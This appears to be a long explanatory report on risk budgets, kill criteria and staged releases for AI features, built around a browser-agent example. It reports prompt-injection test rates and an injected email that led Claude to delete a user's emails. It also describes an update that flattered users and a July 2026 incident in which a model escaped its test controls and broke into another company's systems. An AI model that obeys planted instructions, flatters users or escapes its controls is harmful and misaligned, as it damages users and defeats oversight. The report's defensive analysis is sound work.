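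The three researchers also compared their method with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users because they had only group statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the stages without a budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the method produced with a 1 percent tolerance and most of the budget reserved for the last two stages. The researchers suggest that a company can infer a risk budget from a past release in this way.

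### A budget of 30 harmful purchases

This method works best when most users' results carry some information. Harms such as hijacked payments are so rare that an early group of users may not experience any. If the company estimated variability from that group alone, it would find no variability and conclude that the feature was safe. Counting events is simpler for rare harms.

Suppose the company adds a smaller stage before the 20,000-volunteer trial. For this stage, it allows up to 30 harmful purchases, meaning orders that the user didn't want and can't fully reverse, and accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding that number. Its testers have completed 3,000 tasks without a harmful purchase. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 1,000, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate. After n trials without a harmful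 event, this bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

If harmful purchases occur independently and at a constant rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A stage of 30,000 tasks would produce 30 harmful purchases on average, but would exceed the company's budget of 30 about 45 percent of the time. Lowering the average to about 22 reduces that chance to 5 percent, so the next stage can include about 22,000 tasks, or one week of orders from 4,400 volunteers.

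The size of the next stage depends on the results of this one. The company can combine the 3,000 test tasks with the 22,000 live ones, recalculate the upper bound and apply the same 5 percent tolerance to the remaining budget.

| Harmful purchases in 22,000 tasks | Budget left | Upper bound on the rate, per 10,000 tasks | Size of the following stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.2 | 187,000 tasks |
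| 4 | 26 | 3.7 | 52,000 tasks |
| 15 | 15 | 9.2 | 11,000 tasks |
| 25 | 5 | 14 | 1,900 tasks |

If each of two stages has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the budget, the chance for the whole release can reach almost 10 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, the company has to divide that tolerance between the stages, as Li, Mao and Bojinov do. This reduces the first stage from 22,000 tasks to about 21,000.

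The figure of 22,000 tasks is more cautious than it looks, because it assumes a nearly worst-case rate and then also allows for bad luck. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent. A Bayesian calculation avoids this by starting from a prior assumption and weighting every possible rate by how well it fits the data. If the company starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the chance of exceeding the budget in 22,000 tasks is about 2 percent, and a 5 percent tolerance would permit about 29,600 tasks.

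Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that worst-case inputs can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a genetic screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent when calculated with the worst-case rate of false alarms, but 5.3 percent when calculated with all the available information. They recommend working with the full range of uncertainty, but their results show that the answer depends heavily on the prior assumption when no events have occurred. For the browser agent, 22,000 is probably the better choice, since anyone can check the calculation and the extra caution protects users.

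Assuming that harmful purchases are independent can make a larger difference. If they come in batches of ten, because one hijacked page catches ten volunteers at a time, the average number in 22,000 tasks could still be 22, but four batches would break the budget, and the chance of four or more is about 18 percent. The clean test record would also be weaker evidence, because 3,000 tasks could easily miss a problem that occurs in a few large batches.

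The 3,000 clean tasks also lose some of their value whenever the company changes the agent. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a company can use old logs to assess a changed agent. If the company replaces the model, it can rely on the logs only for cases in which the new model acts as the old one did. For the rest, it needs similar past cases, new runs or a wide margin of error. A company that updates the agent's model halfway through a stage should therefore recalculate the stage's size, and may have to return to a small one.

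### Keeping the compartment closed

All these calculations assume that the harm charged to the agent's budget is the harm the agent causes. This remains true only if the company maintains the compartment.

The most obvious threat is that once the agent has used its 30 harmful purchases, its managers may ask to borrow some of the translation tool's unused allowance. Some industries accept a version of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk can be acceptable if risk has been reduced by at least as much elsewhere. This makes sense when the same people gain and lose, such as passengers on a railway that closes one dangerous crossing and opens another. But a safer translation tool doesn't help the merchants who absorb the agent's mistakes. Borrowing also invalidates the 5 percent tolerance,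 which the company calculated for a budget of 30.

Permissions can also connect features whose budgets look separate. The agent might have no email access of its own but share a login with the assistant, which does. A hijacked page could then lead the agent to the user's inbox, and the company might count the loss against the assistant's budget or against neither. Zhao and colleagues list shared memory and tools among the things that link different agents' risks. The company should therefore give the agent its own credentials and check what they can open, instead of just telling it to stay away from email.

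Separate credentials don't help when features fail for the same reason, as when one form of prompt injection works on every feature that shares a model. Aircraft makers face the same problem when systems share power supplies or sensors. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. An AI company could do the same by keeping an additional budget for the model and counting against it every harm that the model's features have in common. When that budget ran out, the company would restrict all the features, even if each had stayed within its own limit.

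### Adding budgets together

A company with twenty experimental features might allow each one a 1 percent chance of a serious incident over a year. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

To keep the total at 5 percent, each of the twenty features could have a risk budget of only about 0.26 percent. A team that considers 1 percent reasonable for its own feature may not realise that nineteen other teams have made the same judgement.

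Links between features change the pattern of incidents but not the expected number. If all twenty features always failed together, the chance of any serious incident would be 1 percent, but twenty would happen at once. The expected number is 0.2 either way. However the features are linked, the chance of at least one incident is no more than 20 percent, the sum of the separate budgets.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same calculation in the US aerospace industry, which used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but a launch with almost no toxic risk could now carry more risk from debris. A combined limit is simpler and more flexible, but separate limits show which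 hazard is growing, so an AI company can use both, with a total for the whole company and a share for each feature.

Campos and colleagues suggest dividing the total risk budget according to expert advice, expected benefits and the company's priorities, so a developer that focuses on coding might allot more of its budget to cyberattack risk. Few developers seem to divide a total budget yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers mostly assess risks one at a time in their safety frameworks and often leave out any method for adding them up.

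### Harms that don't fit in a budget

Expected harm treats a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion loss as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. On paper, either would fit within the browser agent trial's risk budget. The FAA does not accept that equivalence in aviation. It allows failures that significantly reduce safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, but allows catastrophic ones, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, only about once in a billion. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Even for combinations of failures, it generally considers calculations alone insufficient.

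Testing can't establish such low rates. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. AI companies have even less usable data, because severe incidents have been rare and the systems change quickly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls the lack of reliable estimates the main weakness of numerical limits, and recommends that the limits inform major decisions without determining them.

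It is better to remove the feature's ability to cause catastrophic or irreversible harms and budget only for the remaining risks. The browser agent doesn't need to sign loans, transfer savings or delete a user's files to buy train tickets. If the company blocks those actions outside the model, where a hijacked page can't change the rules, it no longer has to estimate how often the agent would misuse them. The drawback is that some users will want those functions.

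A budget also fails if people don't report harm. Some volunteers won't notice a wrong purchase, and others won't bother to complain about a $12 charge. If volunteers report only one in four harmful purchases, the company will count 30 when there have been 120. *G-CARB* (2026), which sets a harm budget for AI agents, warns that treating an incomplete record of harms as complete could encourage unsafe deployment. It adds that its guarantee applies to average harm, not to each task.

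The company can look for hidden harms by checking a random sample of orders with the users who placed them. If a check of 3,000 orders finds no unreported harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. That would mean 22 hidden harmful purchases in a stage of 22,000 tasks, which would use most of the budget. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty. Until the company has checked one, it should set aside part of the budget for harms it hasn't found.

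Logs that record when each event happened also help. Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 recorded runs of an AI agent to estimate the effect of a stricter safety check that would stop the agent before risky steps. When the log recorded whether a run had caused harm but not at which step, they couldn't tell whether the check would have come in time, and the highest rate of harm consistent with the evidence rose by as much as 2.5 times. A browser agent's log should therefore record when each payment, warning and refund occurred, because the company can't recover this timing later.

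### Does a budget become permission to spend it?

Critics of risk budgets can object that the word "budget" encourages harm. A household that budgets $200 for restaurants may feel free to spend all of it, and a product team allowed 30 harmful purchases may stop worrying about the first 29. Campos and colleagues even write that developers are "permitted to 'spend'" risk up to their limit.

One reply is to add a duty to reduce harm below the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", which comes from a 1974 British workplace safety law and has spread to nuclear power, shipping and other industries. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable. Below that limit, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a confirmation screen for unfamiliar shops would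 halve the agent's harmful purchases, the company would have to add it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, even if 25 of the 30 harmful purchases in the budget were unused. Critics call the principle vague and say it can cause harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation. A company could make it more precise by stating in advance how much it will spend to prevent one harmful purchase.

The other reply is that a company without a budget also accepts harm, but doesn't say how much. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers already define their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders mostly can't tell what it is. Users and regulators can at least dispute a written limit. This answers the claim that budgets create a willingness to cause harm, but it doesn't show that any particular budget is fair. A company that has to refund every loss out of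 its own budget has a much stronger case for fairness than one that leaves merchants with the losses.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that setting a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was acceptable, but gives it more reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different people estimate different steps. For the browser agent, one assessor could estimate how often users will come across hijacked pages, another how often the agent will follow the instructions on them, and another how much money banks will recover. None of them would know which answer keeps the feature within its budget.

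## What must a kill criterion say to be usable?

Once a company has set a feature's budget, it needs a kill criterion that people can follow reliably. The criterion must specify a measure, a threshold, a period, a minimum sample, a person who decides, an action, a deadline and conditions for relaunch.

Suppose the company writes this kill criterion for the browser agent's 90-day trial: "If the agent makes too many bad purchases during the trial, the team will review the situation and respond appropriately." Everyone could approve this criterion and still disagree about what it requires. The table compares it with a stronger version, which keeps the limits of $100,000 and five hijacked payments and adds one on the rate of harmful purchases.

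| Part | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Bad purchases" | Money lost, hijacked payments, and harmful purchases per 1,000 orders, found by asking users about 600 random orders a day |
| Threshold | "Too many" | $100,000 lost, a sixth hijacked payment, or strong evidence that more than 1 order in 1,000 is harmful |
| Period | "During the trial" | Orders placed from day 1 to day 90, even if the user discovers the problem later |
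| Minimum sample | None | Answers about 6,000 orders by day 14, or the agent stops until the company has them |
| Decider | "The team" | The head of payment security or a named deputy, who confirms the figures but can't overrule them |
| Action | "Review" and "respond appropriately" | Turn the agent off for every volunteer, cancel orders that shops haven't shipped, and tell the affected users |
| Deadline | None | One hour after the figures reach a threshold |
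| Relaunch | Not mentioned | A written explanation of the cause, a tested fix, approval from outside the product team, and a restart with fewer users and a new budget |

### What fails when a part is missing

If the measure is vague, a team can choose the most flattering version later. "Bad purchases" could mean bad orders per thousand, users affected or money lost, and if a few users lose a lot, only the money lost will look alarming. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing plans for medical trials, asks for four details about each outcome: what to record for each participant, how to express it, how to combine the results for a group, and when to measure it. It reports that the main outcomes in published trials often differ from those in the original plans, and that the changes favour statistically significant results.

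A threshold can be ambiguous even when it is a number. *The SURV1VE trial*, the plan for testing a newborn resuscitation method, lists a 25 percent increase in deaths among its stopping rules. If that means a relative increase, five deaths against four would be enough to meet the rule. If it means 25 percentage points, it would take many more. Unlike a board of medical experts at a scheduled review, an engineer on call at night can't settle which meaning applies.

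Mind the Product gives the example of a shop that will restore its old checkout if the completion rate drops below 68 percent within 14 days. The fixed period prevents the team from repeatedly postponing the decision to wait for another week's figures. But the rule has no minimum sample, so if three people reach the checkout on the first morning and one leaves, the rate is 67 percent and the shop has to roll back.

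Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a web test that reported a 337 percent improvement from only 157 visitors. With the usual settings, an experiment needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

users in each group, where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a 10 percent improvement, that website would have needed 41,642 users per group. Small samples produce false results and exaggerate the real effects they do detect. But a lack of data shouldn't count as a clean record either, which is why the strong criterion stops the agent if the company has too few answers by day 14.

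When no particular person is responsible for deciding, everyone can wait for someone else to act. Mind the Product recommends that every flag have a named owner in the product team, but that owner may have the most to lose from a shutdown. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how the United States monitors new vaccines, argues that investigators must be free from outside influence, partly because companies have invested so much by the time a vaccine reaches the market.

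If a kill criterion requires only a "review", the feature keeps running during the review. A deadline for acting doesn't help much if the company takes weeks to notice the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore recommends setting a target, proportionate to the risk, for the average time to detect a problem.

Without relaunch conditions, a team could turn the agent off at night and on again in the morning. Medical trials differ in who controls a restart. *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of the sedative dexmedetomidine, requires researchers to stop after one drug-related death and get new ethics committee approval before restarting. In the SURV1VE trial, the sponsor or lead investigator can lift a suspension after correcting the problem, but must send the ethics committee the supporting data. The dexmedetomidine trial's rule is safer for the browser agent because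 the people who want the agent back can't approve its return.

### False alarms, late alarms and repeated checking

A low threshold stops harmful features sooner but also stops more harmless ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robot monitoring, notes that an alarm isn't false just because someone acted on it and prevented the failure. So shutting down a feature wasn't necessarily a mistake just because no harm followed.

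Checking the figures every day doesn't avoid the trade-off if the team uses an ordinary significance test, which isn't designed for repeated checks. At the 5 percent level, a single check gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the team checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19 percent. Random variation sometimes pushes the results past the threshold briefly, and a team that checks more often is more likely to catch one of those moments. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh note in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that a team that never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

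Netflix developers made this mistake when they tested new software on a small group of users. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and checked the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A sequential test, which allows for continuous checking, gave none.

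The sequential test was also fast enough to be useful. In one real release, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a fault that prevented some videos from playing. Netflix's existing method would have taken at least 30 minutes. The sequential test compares the whole distribution of results, not just the averages, so it can detect a change that makes long waits longer for people with slow connections while the average stays the same.

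A simple version for the browser agent needs only a count. Suppose the company can accept 1 harmful purchase per 1,000 orders but not 2, since the higher rate, at $50 a mistake, would put expected losses over the budget. After each answer from a user, the company calculates

L = 2ˣ × e^(−λ),

where x is the number of harmful purchases found so far and λ is the number expected at the acceptable rate, or 1 for every 1,000 orders checked. L is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the results would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. The company stops the agent as soon as L reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that it will tolerate. For a 5 percent chance, that means L = 20.

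This works because, if the agent's true rate of harmful purchases is acceptable, L behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Each harmful purchase doubles L and each harmless one reduces it slightly, and these changes balance out on average. Such a gambler, starting with $1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often anyone checks the balance.

| Orders checked | Harmful purchases expected at the acceptable rate | Number that triggers an ordinary test, used once | Number that triggers the sequential test |
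|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 29 | 34 |

The company can check continuously if it accepts a slightly higher threshold at each point. If the agent's true rate is 2 in 1,000, the sequential test stops it after about 8,400 checked orders on average, or 14 days at 600 a day. By then the agent will have made about 400 harmful purchases at a cost of $20,000, or about $10,000 for each week of waiting. Accepting a 20 percent chance of a false alarm would shorten the wait to 8 days, and allowing only 1 percent would lengthen it to 21.

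The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, think it is probably prudent to require less evidence to stop a medical trial for harm than for benefit. But they warn that early results tend to be exaggerated, and that wrongly abandoning a good treatment harms future patients. Losing the browser agent for a few weeks would only inconvenience most volunteers, so a false-alarm rate of 5 or even 20 percent seems reasonable. A feature that reads web pages aloud to blind users would need a lower rate.

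### When the test's assumptions fail

Like the budget calculations, this test assumes that harmful purchases are independent. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) reports that even a sequential test at Uber gave too many false alarms when it treated repeated visits by the same person as independent. The researchers corrected this by estimating how much results varied between groups of users.

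Earlier results may also change. A purchase that looks harmful on Monday may be fully refunded by Friday, and late complaints can add to the count. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, which concerns drugs and vaccines, points out that most sequential methods assume old data stay the same. The company could run the formal test only on orders old enough to have settled, and use provisional figures to decide whether to pause sooner.

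The team must also choose the size of the increase it wants to detect. The vaccine investigators found that this choice could reverse their conclusion. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20 percent, a test designed to detect a 20 percent increase would favour the conclusion that the risk had risen, but a test designed to detect a doubling would favour no increase. They adopted a method that estimates the increase from the data. For the browser agent, a test for a doubling is defensible because a 20 percent increase would bring the expected cost to only about $77,000, which is within the budget.

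Asking users about 600 orders a day is expensive, and some won't answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to collect evidence. A second AI model judges a large number of cases, and the company uses a small sample with known correct answers to estimate and remove the bias in its judgments. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model judges poorly, though it would then probably do little to speed up detection.

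### What the numbers miss

Experienced testers may notice a problem before anyone has a way to measure it. Before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI withdrew the update soon after release because it flattered users too much. A tester of the browser agent might notice that it has started pushing users towards hasty decisions, even though every order so far has been correct.

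Rates are little help with rare, severe events. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that even randomised medical trials are often too small to detect them. A criterion can instead name events that are each enough to stop the experiment, as a drug-related death is in the dexmedetomidine trial. For the browser agent, one such event could be sending a user's passport details to a fraudulent website.

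Dependence develops slowly and can make the figures look better. Volunteers who come to trust the agent may stop reading its confirmation screens, and complaints would then fall because fewer people were checking. With the volunteers' permission, the company could put a few deliberate mistakes into draft orders, record how many they catch, and cancel the rest before payment. If they catch 80 percent in the first week but only 40 percent in the twelfth, they are losing the ability to supervise the agent. Other effects may take a year to appear, so the company would need to follow up with the volunteers after the trial ends.

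Teams can also learn to satisfy a measure without reducing the harm. Giving faster refunds could lower the number of harmful purchases and help users, but hiding the complaint form could lower recorded losses without helping them. A team could also make the agent ask for confirmation so often that users approve everything, then classify the mistakes as the users' own choices. This would be harder if someone outside the team ran the user survey and classified the answers, although the team would still control the product users describe.

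### Using judgement within limits

A criterion can include this kind of evidence if it fixes in advance who may raise a concern, what happens next and when it ends. *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, the analysis plan for the WOMAN-2 medical trial, combines judgement with a numerical threshold. An independent committee may reveal the results early only if they prove beyond reasonable doubt that the treatment is harmful or beneficial and would substantially change what doctors prescribe. According to the plan, no purely mathematical rule can define reasonable doubt, but the difference between the groups should generally be at least three standard errors, much stricter than the usual threshold of about two.

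The browser agent needs a different arrangement, because its testers may have concerns they can't quantify. Before the trial, the company could name five testers from outside the product team and ask each one weekly whether they have seen behaviour that would make them unwilling to let a relative use the agent. If two say yes and describe what they saw, the company turns the agent off for up to seven days. Within that time, the head of payment security must either withdraw it or give all five testers a written reason for continuing. If neither happens by the deadline, the agent stays off.

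Judgement can stop the agent before it reaches a numerical threshold but can't keep it running afterwards. But nervous testers could interrupt a good product several times, and testers who know that stopping the agent will set colleagues back a week may keep quiet. Requiring two testers to agree reduces the first problem but may make the second worse, since the only worried tester has less reason to speak up.

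### Automatic shutdown, mandatory review or expiry

Automatic shutdown is most useful when harm grows quickly and software can detect it. *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to human judgement. The browser agent's spending limit suits automatic shutdown because software can add up losses and stop the agent at any hour without human approval, but a tester's unease needs a person to assess it.

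US vaccine monitoring shows why some alarms need a review. The system produced ten alarms over three years. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, while the other nine had causes unrelated to safety, such as data errors and changes in how clinics recorded diagnoses. If each alarm had automatically suspended a vaccine, nine suspensions would have been mistakes that left people without protection.

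Reviews have the opposite weakness, because reviewers can explain away a real problem. At Airbnb, about four out of five flagged launches went ahead after review. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the feature off during the review, so that its supporters have a reason to finish quickly instead of gaining from every delay. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging to asking for human confirmation, pausing the system or isolating it. The browser agent could ask users to approve every purchase while reviewers examine a minor alarm, and stop entirely for a serious one.

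A feature with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Google's Chrome browser does this with "origin trials", which let websites use experimental browser features for a fixed period. According to Chrome's *developer guide*, the browser also disables a trial automatically if more than 0.5 percent of all Chrome page loads use the feature. This helps prevent an unfinished feature from becoming an unofficial standard. In *Changing the "fuse" threshold to allow short-term experimentation even by large sites?* (2017), a discussion among browser developers, one participant wanted to automate the limit as soon as possible, because otherwise somebody might have to decide whether to disable a suddenly popular experiment and risk breaking a well-known website.

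Expiry is the best of the three designs for slow or unforeseen harms, because the feature ends without anyone having to prove that it is harmful. It offers no protection before the expiry date, though, and renewal can become a formality. A company can prevent this by requiring evidence of safety before each renewal. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), an analysis of 1,296 experiments at Spotify, describes such a test for staged rollouts. A change goes ahead only if, for every guardrail metric, the data rule out a decline larger than a set margin, so a change with too little data fails.

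The browser agent could use all three designs. Software would stop it when losses or hijacked payments reached their limits, testers' concerns would start a review during which the agent stayed off, and its permission to operate would expire on day 90. The company should tell volunteers about the expiry when they sign up, because people who expect to lose the agent in three months are less likely to rely on it and will have less reason to object when it shuts down.

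## What limits do AI companies set on new features and models?

Anthropic has released a browser agent much like the one in the working example. In 2025 it gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension that lets Claude, its AI model, read web pages, click links and fill in forms for them. The agent is now available on every paid Claude plan. Anthropic published its test results at each step, so outsiders can follow how it set up a compartment and then widened it.

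### Anthropic's browser agent

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes several limits Anthropic set on the pilot. Anthropic drew participants from a waitlist of Max plan subscribers and asked for people whose work was not sensitive or critical to safety. It blocked websites in high-risk categories such as financial services. Users chose which other sites Claude could open, and Claude asked them before buying or publishing anything or sharing personal data.

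Anthropic then ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, to measure how often prompt injection got past its defences. The new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent. One attack they stopped used an email made to look like it came from the user's employer, which asked for a mailbox clean-up. Without the safeguards, Claude had deleted the user's emails without checking. All the tests used an optional "autonomous mode" in which Claude asks for permission less often, so people on the default settings had some extra protection.

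The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2 percent a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. That standard would rule out nearly every agent, but his objection to the number is reasonable, since an attacker who can try nine times will usually succeed at least once. The strongest defence of the pilot is that limiting it to a thousand informed volunteers also limits the possible losses. Anthropic argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of sites and requests that real users would bring.

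Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to study more kinds of attack and get the success rates "much closer to zero", but it didn't say how close. It has since widened access twice.

| Release | Who could use the agent | Test | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 test cases | 11.2 percent |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4 percent (Opus 4.5 model) |
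| General release, 2026 | Every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0 to 0.3 percent (newest models) |

Much of the improvement in the last column is real, but the figures come from three different tests. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Anthropic retired an older test because none of its attacks succeeded against the company's newest models any more. Anthropic also ran the harder replacement on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, about twelve times the rate Anthropic had reported when it opened the beta. An Anthropic help page gives another figure, below 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8, from internal tests that combine known attacks.

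If Anthropic had promised to expand only once fewer than 2 percent of attacks succeeded, the agent would have passed in November and failed badly on the later test, although nothing about it had changed. A company that sets a numerical condition for expansion therefore has to specify the test and what happens when a harder one replaces it. Usefully, Anthropic ran the new test on the old model, so readers could see how much of the change in results came from the test.

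Anthropic's conditions for expansion concern only the rate at which attacks succeed, which, like a budget per 1,000 requests, doesn't limit the total harm. Suppose each user's agent opens 50 pages a day and one page in 100,000 carries an attack (both figures are invented). With 1,000 users and an 11.2 percent success rate, an attack would succeed about once every 18 days. With a million users and a 0.3 percent rate, three would succeed every two days. There would be 27 times as many successful attacks per day, even though the success rate had fallen by a factor of 37.

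The general release gave the agent more permissions as well as more users. Claude now goes ahead with actions that a separate classifier judges safe and consistent with the user's request, unless the user turns this off. A good classifier may well be safer than a user who has stopped reading confirmation requests. But if losses rise, Anthropic will find it harder to tell whether the new users or the new permissions caused the increase.

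Anthropic did not publicly state, for the pilot or the later releases, what result would make it withdraw the agent, and the pilot had no end date. When Anthropic opened the beta, it acknowledged that a success rate of 1 percent was still a "meaningful risk", but outsiders can't tell from its posts what rate would have been too high.

### One model, two products

A company can also give a group of customers a less restricted version of the same model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so it is available to everyone. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains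 in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks those safeguards.

The split exists because the same request can be useful from one person and dangerous from another. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may both ask how to exploit a newly discovered flaw in hospital software. Their requests may look identical, so a single set of safeguards would have to refuse both or help both. Verification lets Anthropic establish who is asking before the conversation starts. It can still fail if an approved organisation employs a dishonest person or loses a password.

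Fable's compartment has a different weakness, because only safeguards keep its users from the model's dangerous knowledge. When a company stops a browser agent from transferring savings, the agent cannot do it for anyone. But if someone finds a way around Fable's safeguards and posts it online, the barrier between the two products disappears for everyone who reads the post. A risk budget for Fable would have to allow for that possibility, whose likelihood depends much more on the number of determined attackers than on the number of ordinary users.

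Fable and Mythos would also need a joint budget for flaws in the model they share. Products built on one model can still get different results. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an earlier pair, also shared one model, but in Anthropic's latest browser tests, no attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. The difference is so small that it may be due to chance.

Users must pass verification before they can start using Mythos. A kill criterion would have to specify when they must stop, for example by suspending a verification program after a certain number of confirmed misuses by approved organisations.

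### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's published rules deal with much larger harms than a browser agent's bad purchases. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage or losses.

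The browser agent's $100,000 budget is one ten-thousandth of that sum. Twenty million separate wrong purchases at $50 each would add up to $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. One prompt injection that hijacked millions of agents on the same day might count as a single incident, so the framework could still apply to such products. Other rules would have to cover their everyday harms.

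OpenAI sorts severe risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. For most of these, it describes three tiers of capability. A model in the lowest cyber tier gives about as much help as public sources do, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier lets a small organisation attack on a scale it couldn't manage before, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a one-line goal.

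Before launching a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance. A high score indicates that the model may have reached a new tier, so the company looks for further evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators. It treats each result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't release the model until extra safeguards have reduced it.

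OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a real launch criterion, and its cautious treatment of uncertain results is a strength. However, it doesn't give the pass marks or the probability of severe harm that OpenAI considers acceptable, so outsiders can check only that the company followed a process. The people who make the decision also run the business. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

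The rules become vaguer after launch. OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". A kill criterion would also need an instruction to withdraw the model when such a condition occurs, and that instruction is missing.

For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model. A serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities could lead to an update. The company also considers every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the older one. A separate incident plan requires staff to judge how severe an event is, find its cause and contain it, but the public framework doesn't specify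 a level of severity at which a model must be taken offline.

METR lists halting commitments among the common elements of frontier safety policies. These commitments, like OpenAI's, protect the public from unreleased models, but they don't cover what a company should do about a model that millions of people already use.

### Reviews before research, staff use and release

OpenAI added more checkpoints after July 2026, when a model in an internal test got past its controls and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

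OpenAI uses different safeguards for research and internal use because the risks differ. During research, it doesn't yet trust a model's training to keep it from doing harm, so it relies on containment. It trains frontier models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, and replays records of past programming sessions to see how the model behaves.

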